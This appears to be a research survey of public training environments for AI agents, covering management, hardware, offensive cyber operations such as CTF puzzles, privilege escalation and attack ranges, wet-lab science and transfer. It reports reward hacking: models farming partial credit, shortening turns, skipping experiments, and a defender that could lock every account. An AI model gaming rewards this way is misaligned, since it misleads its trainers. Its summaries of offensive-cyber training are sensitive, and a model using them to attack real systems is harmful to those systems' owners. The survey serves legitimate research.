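Public benchmarks contain scattered management tasks, but none of the collections described here is a training environment dedicated to management. APEX-Agents includes consulting tasks, but O\*NET classifies management consultants under business and financial operations, so a count based on its job families wouldn't put these tasks under management. GDPevo has tasks on procurement, inventory and employee records, but these are mainly administrative.

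Developers can already generate training tasks for the documents managers use. *Agent-R²* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on 1,000 generated office tasks, in which the agent produces files and a model grades them against a rubric. An environment for writing budgets or project plans could work the same way.

Judging the decisions behind those documents is harder. Wang and colleagues point to unclear objectives and results that depend on long chains of earlier choices. A reorganization may take a year to show results, and nobody can replay the year with a different decision. Management also depends heavily on dealing with people, which few of the benchmarks test. A simulated company could supply the staff and the consequences of each decision, but the agent would learn whatever the simulation's designers believed about good management.

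### Engineering and hardware design

VerilogEval is the only hardware-design benchmark in Luo and colleagues' tables. It tests models on 156 problems in Verilog, a language that describes digital circuits. Hardware design is probably the easiest branch of engineering to turn into training tasks because, as in software, the design is text and its behavior can be checked automatically, here with a simulator. But a circuit that works in simulation may still be too slow, or too large to manufacture economically.

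Mechanical and structural engineering are harder to assess. Much of the work uses commercial design software, whose licences may prevent an environment builder from distributing copies. Companies also tend to keep detailed designs private. A simulator can check whether a bracket bends too far under a given load, but problems with wear or manufacturing may appear only much later. These obstacles make a shortage of environments plausible but don't prove there is one. A search for particular design programs and file formats could well find environments that general surveys miss.

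### Coverage by domain on 5 December 2026

In this table, a large training set has at least 5,000 public training tasks, and a small one has fewer. "Benchmark only" means the public tasks were built mainly for testing. The table leaves out offensive cyber operations and laboratory work because each needs a separate search. The entries for the professional domains rely on published descriptions, not trial downloads or training runs.

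| Domain | Public supply | Main examples | How checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | Large training set | SWE-smith, Scale-SWE | Prime Intellect's task counts and validation; published training runs |
| Terminal work | Large training set | TMax, Terminal-Lego | Developers' task counts; published training runs |
| Search | Large training set, usually without a search tool | WideSeek, PaperSearchQA | Prime Intellect's task counts and descriptions |
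| Web and computer use | Large training set | CUA-Gym, WebAnything | Developers' papers and training results |
| Office tools | Large training set | Agent World Model | Developers' paper and results on outside benchmarks |
| Medicine: record queries | Large training set, with restricted patient data | EHR-Complex, EHR-RobustGym | Training and test counts in papers; training results for EHR-RobustGym |
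| Medicine: rule-based orders | Small training set, release unconfirmed | MedAgentBench-v3 | Paper's task counts and training results |
| Medicine: complete workflows | Benchmark only | PhysicianBench | Task counts in the MedUIGym paper |
| Law: predicting judgments | Small training set, release unconfirmed | LegalEvolver | Paper's description of its training data |
| Law: legal practice | Benchmark only | APEX-Agents | Paper and its statement of open release; LegalWorld excluded until released |
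| Finance: analysts' work | Benchmark only | APEX-Agents, FrontierFinance | Published descriptions; no dedicated search |
| Management | Benchmark only, with scattered tasks | GDPval, GDPevo | Wang and colleagues' count; no dedicated search |
| Hardware design | Benchmark only | VerilogEval | Luo and colleagues' taxonomy; no dedicated search |
| Mechanical and structural engineering | No environment found | None | General surveys only, so absence is unconfirmed |

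## Offensive cyber operations

Two of the three kinds of offensive cyber work considered here, capture-the-flag (CTF) puzzles and flaw reproduction, now have public training tasks. For the third, network operations, nearly all the public material is for measuring agents rather than training them. In a CTF puzzle, the solver has to recover a hidden string of text called a flag. In flaw reproduction, the agent has to trigger a known bug in real software. In network operations, it has to work its way through several machines, sometimes against defenders.

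### Capture-the-flag puzzles

Capture-the-flag (CTF) puzzles suit reinforcement learning because a program can check the flag. *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács, June 2025) introduced Random-Crypto, a set of 5,000 generated cryptography puzzles for training and 50 hand-checked ones for testing. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO and let it run Python code up to four times per puzzle. The share of unseen puzzles it solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 35% to 88%.

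The correct flag earned a reward of 1.0. A valid tool call, code that ran and a properly formatted answer together earned up to 0.8 more, even if the flag was wrong. On hard puzzles the model almost never found the flag, so it learned to collect the smaller rewards instead of working toward a solution. Muzsai and colleagues therefore trained only on the easy puzzles. The collection's 5,000 puzzles also come from only 50 types, so they are less varied than their number suggests.

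Other kinds of CTF puzzle still lacked training environments that summer. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) explained in *Cyber-Zero* that the original setups for security challenges were often short-lived or restricted. They instead had language models turn people's written solutions into simulated trajectories, without running any of the puzzles. Fine-tuning on these trajectories raised scores on three CTF benchmarks by up to 11.4 percentage points.

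The same team released runnable challenges later that August. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) packages 658 challenges from 50 competitions in containers. Of these challenges, 650 passed every check in three separate builds. The paper lists 11 earlier security environments as having no training tasks, but the list omits Random-Crypto.

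Two strong open-weight models solved 274 of the challenges, sometimes with hints from written solutions. The team kept at most two successful attempts per challenge, which left 486 trajectories. Fine-tuning on these improved scores by up to 9.9 points, and the best model, with 32 billion parameters, solved 31.9% of the test challenges on the first attempt. Cyber-Zero used thousands of trajectories to get a similar gain, which suggests that verified attempts improve a model more per example, although neither project ran a controlled comparison.

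The CTF-Dojo paper covers only supervised fine-tuning. Someone could use CTF-Dojo's flag checks for reinforcement learning, but the two stronger models never solved 384 of the challenges, so a small model would probably learn nothing from most of those. CTF-Dojo also has 228 cryptography challenges but only 21 on web applications.

Capture-the-flag (CTF) puzzles are becoming less useful for the strongest models. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) cites research in which solve rates on CTF benchmarks rose from 6% to over 75% within twenty months. It also cites a 93% score for Claude Opus 4.6 on Cybench, one of the benchmarks that Zhuo and colleagues used.

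### Reproducing known flaws

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is the main benchmark for this work, built from 1,507 real flaws in 188 software projects. The agent receives a description of a flaw and the project's code, and has to produce a test that triggers the flaw. The best systems in the paper succeeded about 20% of the time, but *CyberFactory* (2026) describes a newer open-weight model, OpenAegis, that succeeds 58.1% of the time with a limit of one hour per task. Its developers trained it on successful attempts at tasks made from other real flaws.

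*Mastermind* (2026) trains a model on CyberGym tasks using GRPO, with partial credit for reaching milestones, so CyberGym is no longer a fair test of that model.

Xiaomi used flaw reproduction at a much larger scale to train its MiMo-V2.6 models. It chose the skill partly because OSS-Fuzz, a public programme that tests open-source software for bugs, has tens of thousands of manually confirmed cases. Xiaomi's engineers considered CyberGym's grader too unreliable to use as a reward, because it compares a program before and after its official repair and can reject correct work if the repair was incomplete. Their own grader uses fixed rules to compare the result with the original bug report. Xiaomi's agents also get a compiled copy of the program, which CyberGym withholds, so scores on the two sets aren't comparable.

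Xiaomi released some of these cyber tasks, about 1,000 vulnerability tasks, in the public suite described earlier. Training on them gave the small demonstration model in *MiMo-V2.6* its 15.7-point gain on Xiaomi's own cyber test. The release provides public tasks based on real flaws, with a grader and a measured gain from reinforcement learning, a combination that was missing in 2025.

### Taking control of one machine

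An intruder who gets into a machine often has only limited permissions at first. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to gain full control of a Linux machine from an ordinary user's account. They generated practice machines with ten types of known weakness and tested the model on 12 separate scenarios, with ten attempts at each. The grader checks whether the agent can read a secret that requires administrator access.

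| Model | Success within 20 rounds |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 40.8% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 79.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, for comparison | 100% |

The training cost about $121, and the team released its code, data and models. But the skill didn't transfer well to unfamiliar weaknesses. All eight of the trained model's failures were on the one scenario whose type of weakness the team had deliberately left out of training. The model also began to overfit when training continued. Its success on generated machines it hadn't trained on fell from 90% to 87%, and from 90% to 75% with a different reward formula. New types of practice machines would probably help more than additional machines of the same ten types.

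The paper first appeared in March 2026. Its revised version still states that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody had previously applied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (rewards that a program can check) to an interactive security task. Random-Crypto had done so nine months earlier. Its agent ran code, read the output and tried again, and a program checked the flag.

The March paper is better evidence that this kind of training works on a single machine than that nobody had tried it before. A narrower claim to be first might be defensible against Muzsai and colleagues' work, since their agent used a Python tool to solve puzzles and never had to take over a machine. But *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes another agent, Pentest-R1, that learned through GRPO from rewards supplied by its environment and performed substantially worse when that stage was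 removed.

### Networks of several machines

A cyber range is a practice network that people or agents can attack without harming real systems. Public ranges with several machines were very hard to find at the start of 2026. *AEGIS*, a January 2026 paper on cyber defence exercises, found only one multi-machine benchmark for language-model agents, MHBench, which wasn't publicly available when the team ran its tests. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues have since used MHBench as an open-source platform.

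In June 2026, Liu, Dai and colleagues released eight ranges with 156 internal machines, along with 15 web applications containing 110 flaws (*AgentCyberRange*). The software resets each range between attempts and checks the results automatically. The best of six systems, GPT-5.5 with Codex, completed 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks. With more detailed hints, it completed 33.0% and 46.3%.

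*RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger collection, with 1,148 generated ranges. These are based on 287 three-stage attack paths, each in four versions with different amounts of surrounding network. Kimi-K3 completed 55.7% of the ranges when told which flaws were present, and 15.4% when given only a starting address and an objective. Across the four models tested, between 24.5% and 47.0% of the attempts that got into the first machine failed to reach the end.

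| Range | Size | Access | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCyberRange | 8 ranges with 156 internal machines | Open | Measurement |
| MHBench | 8 scenarios in Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' tests | Open source | Measurement |
| RangeFactory | 287 attack paths, 1,148 ranges | Attack material and full trajectories under controlled, research-only release | Measurement, with trajectories for possible training |
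| The Last Ones, from the UK's AI Security Institute | One attack with 32 steps | Not open source, according to Liu and colleagues | Measurement |
| CYBER RANGES | Exercises with 20 or more machines | Not public | Exercises for military, government and business clients |

None of the ranges in the table comes with evidence that training on it improves an agent. Jiang and colleagues collected 5,541 trajectories that could support training, but they didn't train a model on them. AgentCyberRange has the technical parts of a training environment, including resets and automatic grading, but its eight networks are too few to teach an agent to handle unfamiliar ones. In *Augmenting Cybersecurity Capabilities with Adversarial RL*, a Stanford student project, Wu and Ho trained attacking and defending agents in a cyber range. They acknowledge that the work still needs repeated runs, longer attempts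 and more varied environments.

### What an active defender changes

In most ranges, no defender responds to the attack. Some of AgentCyberRange's networks include decoy machines and security software, which caught agents out. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues added language-model defenders that could monitor and change the network during an attack.

On two MHBench networks, with six and 30 machines, the attacker captured every flag without a defender and none against the most effective defence. In a military scenario from CYBER RANGES, the defender reduced the number of machines the attacker controlled from all 16 to none. In a business scenario, the defender reduced the number of compromised machines by 45%. The effect is large, although the results come from a small set of scenarios and three of the paper's authors work for CYBER RANGES.

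Results also depend on the defender's strength. In the business scenario, a smaller defending model detected the attacker ten times faster than the stronger one, but it made critical mistakes, including locking itself out. Against it, the attacker took 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender. Anyone publishing a defended range for training would therefore need to specify the defending model as well as the network.

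A defender that always wins is no use for training the attacker, because every attempt gets the same score. A defender that sometimes loses could keep the task at a useful difficulty as the attacker improves. But it would behave differently from one attempt to the next, so some differences in reward would reflect the defender's choices rather than the attacker's skill. A trainer would need more attempts to separate the two effects, and would have to run two models in each attempt.

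### Defensive environments

Defensive work has a similar split, with public training tasks for code and much less for live networks. *CVE-Factory* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) released more than 1,000 runnable tasks in which an agent repairs a known flaw. Fine-tuning on trajectories from these tasks raised Qwen3-32B's score from 5.3% to 35.8% on the project's own benchmark of recent flaws. Its score on Terminal-Bench also rose, from 12.5% to 31.3%, so the benefit extended beyond security.

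*AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem, that coding agents often write software that works but isn't secure. Its training set, AuraGym, has 679 tasks from 344 repositories. The agent adds a feature without being told about the security risk, and separate tests check whether the feature works and whether it is secure. Training Qwen3.5-4B on these tasks raised its success rate by 19.7 percentage points for working code and 6.2 points for secure code. With tests written by people, the gains were 14.9 and 4.4 points. Security improved much less than function in both cases, so agents need more than a few hundred tasks, or better ones, to learn to write secure code reliably.

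Network defence has older public simulators designed for reinforcement learning, including CybORG, CyberBattleSim and Cyberwheel. Some train attackers as well as defenders. But the agent picks from a fixed list of abstract actions in a simplified network, so a language model can't practise typing commands. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that skills learned this way don't transfer to real systems.

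MiniCAGE has 13 machines and two scripted attackers. McFadden, Foley and colleagues used it in *SoK* (2026), a review of 66 papers on reinforcement learning for security. They found an average of 5.8 methodological problems per paper, and 39 of the papers didn't fully specify the environment. They also warn that a badly chosen reward can let a defender score well by locking every account. It is reasonable to count simulators like MiniCAGE as public environments, but they don't fill the gap in realistic network defence.

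Defensive environments can also be used to build offensive ones. Jiang and colleagues took some of the vulnerable software in their attack ranges from CVE-Factory, whose own tasks are about repair.

### Why realistic operations are still scarce

Real networks contain many machines of different kinds. The exercise network in *AEGIS* had 11 servers, 30 Windows computers and five network appliances. A training environment would need a fresh copy of a whole network like this for every attempt, with a full virtual machine for each Windows computer.

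Long attempts add to the cost. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, Kimi-K3's median attempt took about 45 minutes, even though the paths had only three stages. At that rate, a single pass through the collection's 287 paths, with eight attempts at each, would take about 1,700 hours of range time. Professional exercises can take much longer. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues set a guideline of about eight hours for one set of commercial practice networks.

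Some of the scarcity is deliberate. Jiang and colleagues restrict access to their attack guides, working attack code and complete trajectories, and CYBER RANGES doesn't disclose its scenarios. Model providers also impose limits. Muzsai and colleagues found that content moderation often interrupted OpenAI's o3 during their tests. Researchers disagree about whether such environments should be public. Normann and colleagues published theirs, arguing that the scenarios use only documented weaknesses and that open release supports defensive research. Because some developers withhold their work, suitable private ranges may exist even where there are no public ones.

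### Which part of the claim still holds

The table below uses the same size categories as the earlier domain table, and its entries also rely on published descriptions and results.

| Kind of work | Public supply | Main examples | Evidence of training gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography puzzles | Large training set, but from only 50 puzzle types | Random-Crypto | Reinforcement learning |
| Other CTF puzzles | Small training set | CTF-Dojo | Supervised fine-tuning |
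| Reproducing known flaws | Small training set, plus a larger benchmark | Xiaomi's cyber tasks, CyberGym | Reinforcement learning |
| Taking control of one machine | Generated training tasks, from ten types of weakness | Normann and colleagues' environments | Reinforcement learning |
| Operations across a network | Mainly benchmarks | AgentCyberRange, MHBench | None for the open ranges |
| Operations against an active defender | A few benchmark scenarios | AgentCyberRange, MHBench with added defenders | None for the open ranges |

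The claim that offensive cyber operations lack public training environments is no longer true of the whole domain. Random-Crypto had already made it too broad in June 2025, and Xiaomi's release made it wrong for flaw reproduction too. The claim still holds for long operations across realistic networks, especially defended ones. Several open ranges can now measure how well agents carry out such operations, but there is no large public set of these networks with evidence that agents learn from it.

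## Wet-lab protocols and experimental science

Wet-lab work means handling cells, chemicals and other samples at a laboratory bench. Agents can now practise much of what surrounds that work, such as analysing data or steering a simulated robot, but none of the public environments described here runs an agent's attempts as real experiments. People use "laboratory environment" for five quite different things:

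| Kind of work | What the agent does | What a grader can check | Public supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about protocols | Answers a question about a written procedure, or finds a mistake in it | Whether the answer matches the known one | Benchmarks; release of training questions unconfirmed |
| Planning a protocol | Writes or changes a procedure, as text or code | Whether the plan has the required parts | Benchmarks; release of training tasks unconfirmed |
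| Analysing experimental data | Runs statistics or scientific software | Numbers and program outputs | Small training sets |
| Simulated robots and laboratories | Moves a virtual robot or orders virtual experiments | The simulator's hidden state | A small navigation set; only samples of simulated experiments |
| Real automated laboratories | Controls physical equipment | Camera images, sensor readings and measurements | Robot code and demonstrations; no shared laboratory found |

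"Small" again means fewer than 5,000 tasks. The table leaves out biomedical search questions and clinical environments, which train agents to find information or handle patient records.

### Protocols on paper

Questions about protocols are the easiest to grade. For *LABBench2* (2026), experts took working protocols and introduced one error into each that would clearly ruin the result, such as a changed incubation temperature. The model has to name the most important error, and the answer is known in advance because the expert chose it.

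*BioAlchemy* (2026) describes reinforcement learning data drawn from the biology literature, with tests on questions from the original LAB-Bench about protocols and molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA and copying them inside cells). Such questions are easy to produce and score, but they teach knowledge and reasoning more than experimental work, because the agent doesn't act on an experiment or see the results.

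Planning a whole protocol is harder to grade because several plans may work. *LABBench2* replaced LAB-Bench's multiple-choice cloning questions with tasks that require a complete design, including the materials and every step. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) also tests cloning design and protocol development.

*BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) has 149 tasks based on changes scientists made to published protocols. If a scientist doubles the amount of sample, for example, only some later steps need adjusting. A weighted rubric checks whether the answer addresses the steps that depend on the change. Several scientists with PhDs and bench experience reviewed each task, which makes the benchmark credible, but 149 tasks are too few for much training.

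A reward for protocol writing already exists. *Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-based Reward Mechanism* (2025) describes Thoth, a model trained to write protocols. Its developers considered language-model judges too expensive for reinforcement learning, so their reward scores the structured components of each step. Nobody carries out the protocols during training, so a protocol can receive the maximum reward and still fail in the lab because of something the text doesn't mention.

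### Aviary and what followed it

FutureHouse, a nonprofit research organization, released an early open collection of scientific environments in December 2024. Its framework, Aviary, launched with five environments, three of them for scientific tasks: manipulating DNA constructs for cloning, answering research questions from the literature, and making proteins more stable. All three run on a computer, so an agent succeeds in the cloning environment by producing a correct design, without having to put the DNA into a living cell.

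FutureHouse shared the code for its environments, agents and training process. Agents built on small open-weight models, including Llama-3.1-8B, matched or beat the frontier agents of the time and human experts on several tasks, and cost up to 100 times less to run. The result showed early on that small models could learn specialized scientific tasks from environments.

Edison Scientific, which grew out of FutureHouse, now uses Aviary with NVIDIA's NeMo Gym. The company's *accelerating science at scale* lists literature research and bioinformatic data analysis among the training tasks. In the data-analysis environment, the agent edits a notebook (a document that mixes code with its results) one cell at a time. Edison also built BixBench, a benchmark of bioinformatics questions with checkable answers.

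Notebooks can grow too long for a model to read at once. According to NVIDIA's *How to Train Scientific Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Edison therefore shows the agent only the instruction, its past actions and the current notebook. Edison also changed GRPO to compare individual steps instead of whole attempts, which allows rewards during an attempt. The post gives no scores for the trained agent, so it is evidence that the environment is in use but not of how much it helps.

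The cloning environment may not be in Aviary's public repository. NVIDIA says Aviary can do cloning, but lists only mathematics, literature research and data analysis among the repository's environments.

### Scientific code as an environment

Scientific software offers some of the same advantages as ordinary software, including public code and existing tests. *ScienceIDE* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) turned 27 scientific codebases into 64 environments with 2,812 tasks. The agent repairs a deliberately damaged program in 2,515 of them, rebuilds a missing part in 295, and makes a program faster in the other two. Most of the code comes from physics and geoscience. Scirpy, which analyses immune-receptor data from single cells, is a rare biological example.

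An AI agent gets each program running and proposes what to check, and a domain expert reviews which outputs matter and how closely they must match. Many checks use the rule

|c − r| ≤ a + ρ|r|

Here c is the value from the agent's program, r is the reference value, and a and ρ are the absolute and relative tolerances. If the reference is 20, a is 0.1 and ρ is 0.01, the allowed error is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, so a result of 20.2 passes and one of 20.5 fails. For simulations with random or rapidly diverging behaviour, the grader compares quantities such as averages or conserved totals.

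A damaged program may still get many outputs right, so the reward for a repair counts only the improvement:

reward = max(0, (s − f)/(1 − f))

If the damaged program scores 0.6 and the agent's version scores 0.8, the reward is (0.8 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.5. An agent that changes nothing gets zero, whereas some of the benchmarks described earlier gave idle agents credit.

Geng and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B separately on two of the codebases. After 30 steps, its average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.357 to 0.857 for LAPS, which simulates plasmas, and from 0.286 to 0.571 for a model of ocean chemistry. The gains are large, but the tests were small, with 14 and 21 tasks. The instructions gave the file, line and type of each fault, and the test tasks came from the same codebases as the training tasks, so the results don't show that Qwen3.5-4B could find a fault unaided or repair unfamiliar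 scientific software.

In one unsuccessful run, the trainer treated attempts that ran out of turns or tokens as failures, and the model responded by writing shorter and shorter turns. Its average reward rose from 0.339 to 0.573, then collapsed to 0.078. This problem matters for any long scientific task. Geng and colleagues fixed it by including the unfinished attempts in the group average but not training on their tokens.

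Geng and colleagues describe the environments as an open registry, but they have not yet reached their target of releasing 1,000. Nobody has yet independently audited the graders or tested whether they withstand determined attempts to cheat. Even a perfect grader would show only that the repaired code agrees with the reference code, not that the simulation models the ocean well.

### Simulated experiments in Openhagen Worlds

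*Openhagen Worlds* (Lorup, 2026) describes environments built to teach agents which experiment to run, a skill they don't learn from repairing a simulation. In each environment, the agent has to find a hidden fact, such as which part of a circuit is faulty. It runs simulated experiments within a budget and commits to an answer, which a program checks. The suite has 27 families of tasks, from counterfeit-coin puzzles to simulated chemistry, with 178 difficulty levels.

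Lorup includes a level only if the level passes a test with scripted players on 64 instances. A program that reasons correctly from the evidence must succeed at least 75% of the time. The best plausible strategy that skips the reasoning may succeed at most 25% of the time, and known shortcuts at most 35%. This check is stricter than most builders use, but it can detect only the shortcuts that someone thought to script.

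Training on the suite itself had a modest effect. Lorup repeatedly fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter model on successful attempts, mostly its own, and its success rate on the 12 trained puzzle families rose from 0.090 to 0.148. Part of the gain came from formatting actions correctly. In the family that asks about the joint effect of two causes, the model also learned to skip the experiment and answer from observational data alone. It did so in 5 of 23 attempts before training and 19 of 24 afterwards. The resulting estimates were sometimes close enough to pass, so training reinforced this approach.

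Reinforcement learning on two families of laboratory tasks outside the suite produced the larger gains. In a replication task, the agent receives a claimed treatment effect, the original data, a quality-control log and a budget. It analyses the data, commits to a decision about the claim, designs and runs a simulated replication, and then gives a final decision. It can retain, revise or reject the claim, or report that the evidence is insufficient.

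Much of the difficulty is deciding what counts as an independent observation. Suppose a laboratory gives a food supplement to two cages of ten mice and ordinary food to two others. There are 40 mice but only four independent units, because the laboratory assigned the food by cage. An analysis that treats the mice as 40 independent observations will usually look far more certain than it should. The grader recomputes the analysis and rejects a decision based on the wrong unit, even if the decision is right.

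In a method-comparison task, the agent decides whether a new measuring method can replace an established one. It chooses how many patient samples to measure and over what range, then estimates the difference between the methods at two medically important values.

Lorup gave the 9B model a short supervised warm-up on replication tasks, then trained it in two separate runs. One used only replication tasks. The other replaced a third of them with method comparisons. Each of the 16 updates used 24 new tasks with eight attempts at each, and the reward was 1 or 0. These are the success rates on tasks the model had not trained on:

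| Model | Replication | Method comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 9B model before reinforcement learning | 0.221 | 0.141 |
| Replication only, after 8 updates | 0.579 | 0.172 |
| Replication only, after 12 updates | 0.646 | 0.141 |
| Replication only, after 16 updates | 0.721 | 0.125 |
| Mixed training, after 8 updates | 0.508 | 0.219 |
| Mixed training, after 12 updates | 0.646 | 0.359 |
| Mixed training, after 16 updates | 0.583 | 0.328 |
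| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, low effort, same token limits | 0.446 | 0.359 |

The test had 30 replication tasks and eight method-comparison tasks, with eight attempts at each. Training on replication raised successful replication attempts from 53 to 173 out of 240. Successful method-comparison attempts stayed about the same, going from nine to eight out of 64, even though the two kinds of task use much of the same statistics. Adding some method-comparison tasks to the training did help.

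Each run used a single random seed, so nobody knows how much the results would vary if Lorup repeated the training. The 95% interval for the replication gain, 0.400 to 0.596, covers variation between test tasks but not between training runs. The gain is large enough that chance probably doesn't explain all of it. The gap between 0.721 and 0.583 is weaker evidence that mixed training hurts performance on replication, especially since the two runs were level after 12 updates.

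Tests outside the two families give more reason for caution. On a wider set of laboratory analysis questions, the replication-trained model's score rose from 0.501 to 0.605, mainly because it finished more of its answers. Its accuracy on questions it had also answered before training did not change. On 38 workflows built from real cancer-biology data, its score rose from 0.447 to 0.454. The version saved after 12 updates scored 0.586 on these workflows, but they come from only three experiments. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with a larger token limit, scored 0.849 on the wider questions and 0.895 on the workflows.

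Openhagen Worlds doesn't count as a public environment. Openhagen, where Lorup works, licenses the suite to research and industry partners. The public sample has 48 instances from two families, one about debugging programs and one about cause and effect, and includes neither of the laboratory families. Outsiders can test a model through a hosted service, but they can't download the generators to train on them.

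### Simulated robots and real benches

*BioVLN* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 simulated laboratory scenes and 1,667 tasks in which a robot has to navigate to an instrument. The robot can move forward 25 centimetres, turn 30 degrees or stop. It succeeds if it stops close to a position from which someone could operate the instrument, such as in front of a refrigerator's door.

BioVLN has a standard reinforcement learning interface and gives a reward at every step. The robot gains a point for each metre it moves towards the goal and 10 points for reaching it. It loses 0.01 points per step, and another 0.05 on each step within half a metre of an instrument. A 25-centimetre step straight towards the goal earns 0.24 points in open space and 0.19 near an instrument. The published formula would award the 10 points again on every step spent near the goal, so anyone training on it should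 check that the code ends the attempt or awards the bonus only once.

BioVLN's code is public, but Liu and colleagues report no reinforcement learning results. A model trained to imitate routes recorded from a simple exploration program reached 41.9% success in a held-out scene, while the program itself reached 80.0%. The graphics are also weak. GPT-4o recognized the instruments in only about one in seven rendered views and mistook a centrifuge for a yellow trash bin. Nobody has tested whether skills learned in BioVLN carry over to a physical robot, and the tasks end before the robot touches anything.

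Simulators for handling laboratory equipment exist too. *WetRobo* (Oikawa, Endo and colleagues, 2026) mentions two, AutoBio and Pipette, for training and evaluating robot policies on simulated wet-lab tasks.

WetRobo is a kit for physical laboratories. It specifies a robot arm and some ordinary equipment, and includes control code, written rules and 15 recorded demonstrations per task. OpenAI's Codex writes programs to control the arm and revises them based on what the cameras show. Codex has lifted the lid of a dish, removed a bottle cap and opened an incubator door.

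Oikawa and colleagues tested Codex on the bottle-cap task in two laboratories, Lab X and Lab Y, which had different grippers, cameras and lighting. They also fine-tuned a robot policy, a neural network that turns camera images and instructions into movements, on 25 demonstrations from Lab X. The policy worked in Lab X but failed in Lab Y. Codex succeeded in both, taking 62 minutes to get its first grip on the cap in Lab X and 49 minutes in Lab Y.

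The policy's failure shows a risk of training in a single laboratory, but the comparison was uneven. Codex could experiment and rewrite its programs in Lab Y, while the policy had no training there and had to use an unfamiliar gripper. Even so, Codex opened the incubator door only in Lab X. Each result comes from a single period of adaptation, so the success rate for a new laboratory is unknown.

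The kit's code, demonstrations and finished programs are public. To use the kit for reinforcement learning, a team would still need a way to put the cap back after every attempt and a reliable test of success. In WetRobo, Codex writes its own success checks. Using them as the reward would be risky because training could favour whichever checks were easiest to pass.

Small physical errors add up quickly in longer procedures. In *BioAgent* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a two-armed robot prepared and washed laboratory plates in sequences of 20 and 31 operations. With automatic recovery from mistakes, it completed 66% of the shorter runs and 58% of the longer ones. Without it, the rates were 54% and 40%. If each operation in a sequence of 31 worked 98% of the time and failures were independent, the whole sequence would succeed about 53% of the time (0.98³¹).

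Zhang and colleagues ran each task 50 times with recovery and 50 times without, for a total of 200 complete runs. That is a substantial physical test, but one of Lorup's 16 training updates used about as many rollouts.

### Why real experiments remain scarce

Suppose a team needs 10,000 rollouts and can run 100 at a time. Either way, it must run 100 batches:

| Task | Time per rollout | Time for 10,000 rollouts |
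|---|---|---|
| Software task | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| Laboratory experiment | 1 day | 100 days |

Each experiment takes a day, so none can be finished in 100 minutes of laboratory time per slot. Matching the software task's throughput would require running 144,000 experiments at once. If an agent has to see one result before choosing the next experiment, an attempt with three experiments takes three days, and the total becomes 300 days.

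Lorup's replication-only run used 3,072 rollouts and took 9.4 hours on one GPU. If each rollout required a real one-day experiment and 100 experiments could run at once, each update of 192 rollouts would take two days, and the same run would take 32 days.

Some experiments are easier to run in parallel. A common laboratory plate has 96 small wells, so 10,000 single-well tests would fit on 105 plates. Running tests this way could work when each attempt is one choice of conditions, but it wouldn't help much when the agent has to handle equipment or respond to earlier results. The trainer would still have to wait a day between updates.

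Experiments also use up materials and staff time. At an assumed $10 each, 10,000 experiments would cost $100,000, excluding equipment and labour. Resetting a laboratory takes clean equipment and fresh samples that are as similar as possible to the last ones.

Experimental noise distorts the reward in the same way as unstable software tests, but it is harder to remove. If each experiment had a 10% chance of failing for reasons unrelated to the quality of the attempt, about 57% of groups of eight sound attempts would contain at least one false failure (1 − 0.9⁸). Running each experiment three times and taking the majority result would reduce that share to about 20% but triple the number of experiments.

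Simulators avoid the delay of real experiments, but a simulator contains only the biology its designers knew how to model. It may leave out contamination, variation between batches of cells, or a reaction nobody has discovered. Manual skill is also hard to simulate. A person can feel that a cap is stuck or notice that a liquid looks wrong, and written protocols rarely record these cues. Simulators are most useful where the rules are well understood, as in statistics and experimental design.

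Public records are a poor substitute for running the experiments. Published protocols usually describe only the version that worked, and many failed experiments go unpublished, whereas software repositories often preserve both the bug and the fix. Environment builders therefore have plenty of examples of success but few reliable examples of failure, which a simulator or grader needs just as much.

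Safety restrictions keep some biology out of public environments, even where good records exist. Data and detailed methods that could help someone cause biological harm may be available only to approved researchers, or to nobody outside the laboratory that produced them. Public environments can still cover harmless work such as washing plates or checking a statistical analysis.

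## How much a missing environment holds back training

A developer whose domain has no public environment can train elsewhere and hope the skill carries over, fine-tune on recorded trajectories, generate an environment, or buy one. The lack of a public environment matters most when none of these options works well.

### Relying on transfer

*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan et al., January 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B in one of four text environments at a time and tested it in the other three. WebShop is a simulated store. Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing a box across a grid without getting it stuck. ALFWorld consists of household chores, and SciWorld has similar but longer tasks in a simulated laboratory.

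The original model almost never succeeded in SciWorld, so the team first fine-tuned it on expert SciWorld demonstrations and its own attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop. These are the success rates before and after 150 steps of reinforcement learning:

| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld | Average change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 | |
| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 | −6.7 |
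| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 | −4.7 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 | −3.7 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 | −2.2 |

Every score outside the training environment fell, so the best environments in this study are the ones that caused the smallest drops.

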